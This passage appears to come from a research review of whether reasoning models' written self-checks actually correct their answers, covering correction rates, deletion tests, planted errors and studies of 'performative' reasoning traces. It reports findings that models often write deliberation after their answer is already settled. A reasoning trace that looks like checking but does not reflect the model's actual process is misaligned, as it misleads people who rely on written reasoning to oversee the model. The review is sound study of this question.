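| Corrections per 100 reflections if the model fixed every wrong first answer | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Actual net corrections per 100 reflections | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wrong first answers recovered | 67% | 3% |

Corrections are rare on both sets, but for different reasons. The model made few errors on MATH-500 and seems to have corrected most of them, while on AIME 2025 it made many and corrected almost none. The 67% may be too high, because about 6% of the answers that Kang and colleagues extracted were unsuitable, and some of the "wrong first answers" may have been intermediate results. Despite the 3%, the model may still have been really checking its answers, because a model that fails a hard problem may repeat the same mistake when it checks.

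A sensible model should also be reluctant to change its answer. If a fraction a of first answers are right, and a check corrects a fraction c of the wrong ones but spoils a fraction s of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − as.

If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and checking makes five of those answers wrong, checking must also correct all five original errors to keep accuracy the same. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves that, in a simplified step-by-step task, even a checker that isn't strong helps if its rates of false alarms and missed errors stay within certain limits.

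Kang and colleagues' training experiments give better evidence that reflections contribute little to correction. They fine-tuned two models on solutions that were cut off at different points, from the first time an answer was stated to the sixth. Training on the longest solutions raised accuracy by 4.05 percentage points over training on the shortest, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. In another experiment, they varied how many of the training solutions contained a real correction, from none to all. The trained models' chance of replacing a wrong answer with a right one stayed at about 4% to 6%.

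Tsui's fine-tuning greatly improved correction by teaching the model to try to fix planted errors, which it could often do. The models in Kang and colleagues' experiment already reflected often, and they had to correct their own wrong answers to competition problems. The two results seem contradictory but are compatible, because learning to start a check doesn't give a model the ability to finish it.

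### Asking for a better check

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) classified what reasoning models do at each step. Most reflection consisted of reviewing earlier work, and models rarely identified why an attempt had failed or changed their approach as a result. After DeepSeek-R1 gave an answer, further checks corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ's checks corrected none and made three right answers wrong.

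Chen, Wu and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each solution off after the first wrong answer and asked the model, with instructions and examples, to explain what had gone wrong, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62, so they could do better than the empty checks they had produced before. Because all 62 answers were wrong, the test doesn't show whether the method would also lead models to abandon right answers. Some of the gain may come from simply trying the problem again, which a comparison with fresh attempts would show.

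Newer models show signs of improvement. MiniMax-M2 solved more of the problems than DeepSeek-R1, and its solutions were more likely to be right when they included more self-monitoring. This wasn't true of the earlier models. The monitoring may not have caused the success, however, and MiniMax-M2 still rarely identified the cause of an error.

Knowing that an answer is faulty doesn't always help a model fix it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new puzzles in the style of the bat-and-ball problem. Only 59 of the first 256 puzzles met the requirements. Other models flagged the failures, and the original model then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried again. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but in 97 of 120 cases the model repeated the same kind of fault, such as copying a known puzzle. Models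 marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others. Because other models flagged the failures, the experiment tests whether models can act on a critique, not whether they can notice errors themselves. Writing an original puzzle may also be harder than recognising a copied one.

### Deleting the written check

If a written check affects the answer, removing it should sometimes change the answer. Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated its first answer. This cut its token use by 29.9% and lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the text after the first answer corrected some errors. Accuracy fell most on AIME 2025, by 5.8 points.

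Some checks seem to be pure habit. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) noticed that models were less certain about writing the first word of a reflection when it only affirmed earlier work. They blocked "wait" only when the model gave it a low probability. Outputs from five models became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. The remaining reflections may have been the useful ones, since this method removes only those that the model was less likely to start.

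Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for checks that come after a model has already settled on its answer. At each step of a solution, they used the model's hidden states to estimate how much probability it gave to the right answer. In nine open models, this probability was often already stable while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Such steps made up 58.0% of the mismatches between the internal estimate and the text, and 75.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

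But Li, Yang and colleagues selected these steps because the internal estimate hardly moved during them, so it is partly true by definition that they don't affect the answer. More generally, deletion tests can distinguish a sound check from an empty one only when the solution contains something to correct. If the answer is already right, a sound check confirms it, and deleting that check leaves the answer the same.

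### Planting an error in the reasoning

To give models an error to correct, Jia and Mu took problems that a model had already solved, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The altered step might contain a changed number or a confident statement that a wrong option is right. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer.

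| Problems | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Task difficulty mattered much more than the kind of alteration. Changing numbers in the model's written reasoning led to wrong answers in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. The model often followed the planted error on the harder arithmetic task, but recovered easily on school mathematics, where it needed its written reasoning least.

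Gemma's 3.9% looks very different from Tsui's result on school mathematics, where models reached the right answer after only 18.3% of planted errors. This is probably partly because Jia and Mu used only problems Gemma had solved and cut the solution off right after the altered step, so Gemma still had the rest to write and could go back to the numbers in the question.

Reaching the right answer also doesn't show that the model noticed the error, since it may have ignored the altered step and continued its original solution. Jia and Mu used a language model to distinguish recoveries that ignored the error from those that corrected it, but the share labelled as ignoring it ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording of the labelling instructions. Two human annotators agreed with each other on nearly all cases, and often judged that a model had ignored the error where the original labels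 recorded a correction. Estimates of how often models correct themselves in words are therefore much less reliable than the rates of wrong answers.

A model may also have checked a step without writing about it, so a written check that has no effect doesn't show that no check occurred. Some written checks do have an effect. The Countdown model's verdicts depended on an internal comparison and affected whether it kept searching.

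Reasoning training seems to help with planted errors. In Jia and Mu's experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, carried the errors into its answers less often than the other two models. This fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

The position of a planted error can also affect the result. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Qwen 2.5-3B first solved problems correctly in writing. The researchers then replaced the answer line at the end of its reasoning with a wrong one, left the correct steps in place, and asked for the final answer. The model gave the wrong answer in 69% of cases, compared with 63% when the reasoning came from elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may simply copy whichever answer comes last, so altering the last line can make a model seem to rely on its reasoning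 when it has hardly used the earlier steps.
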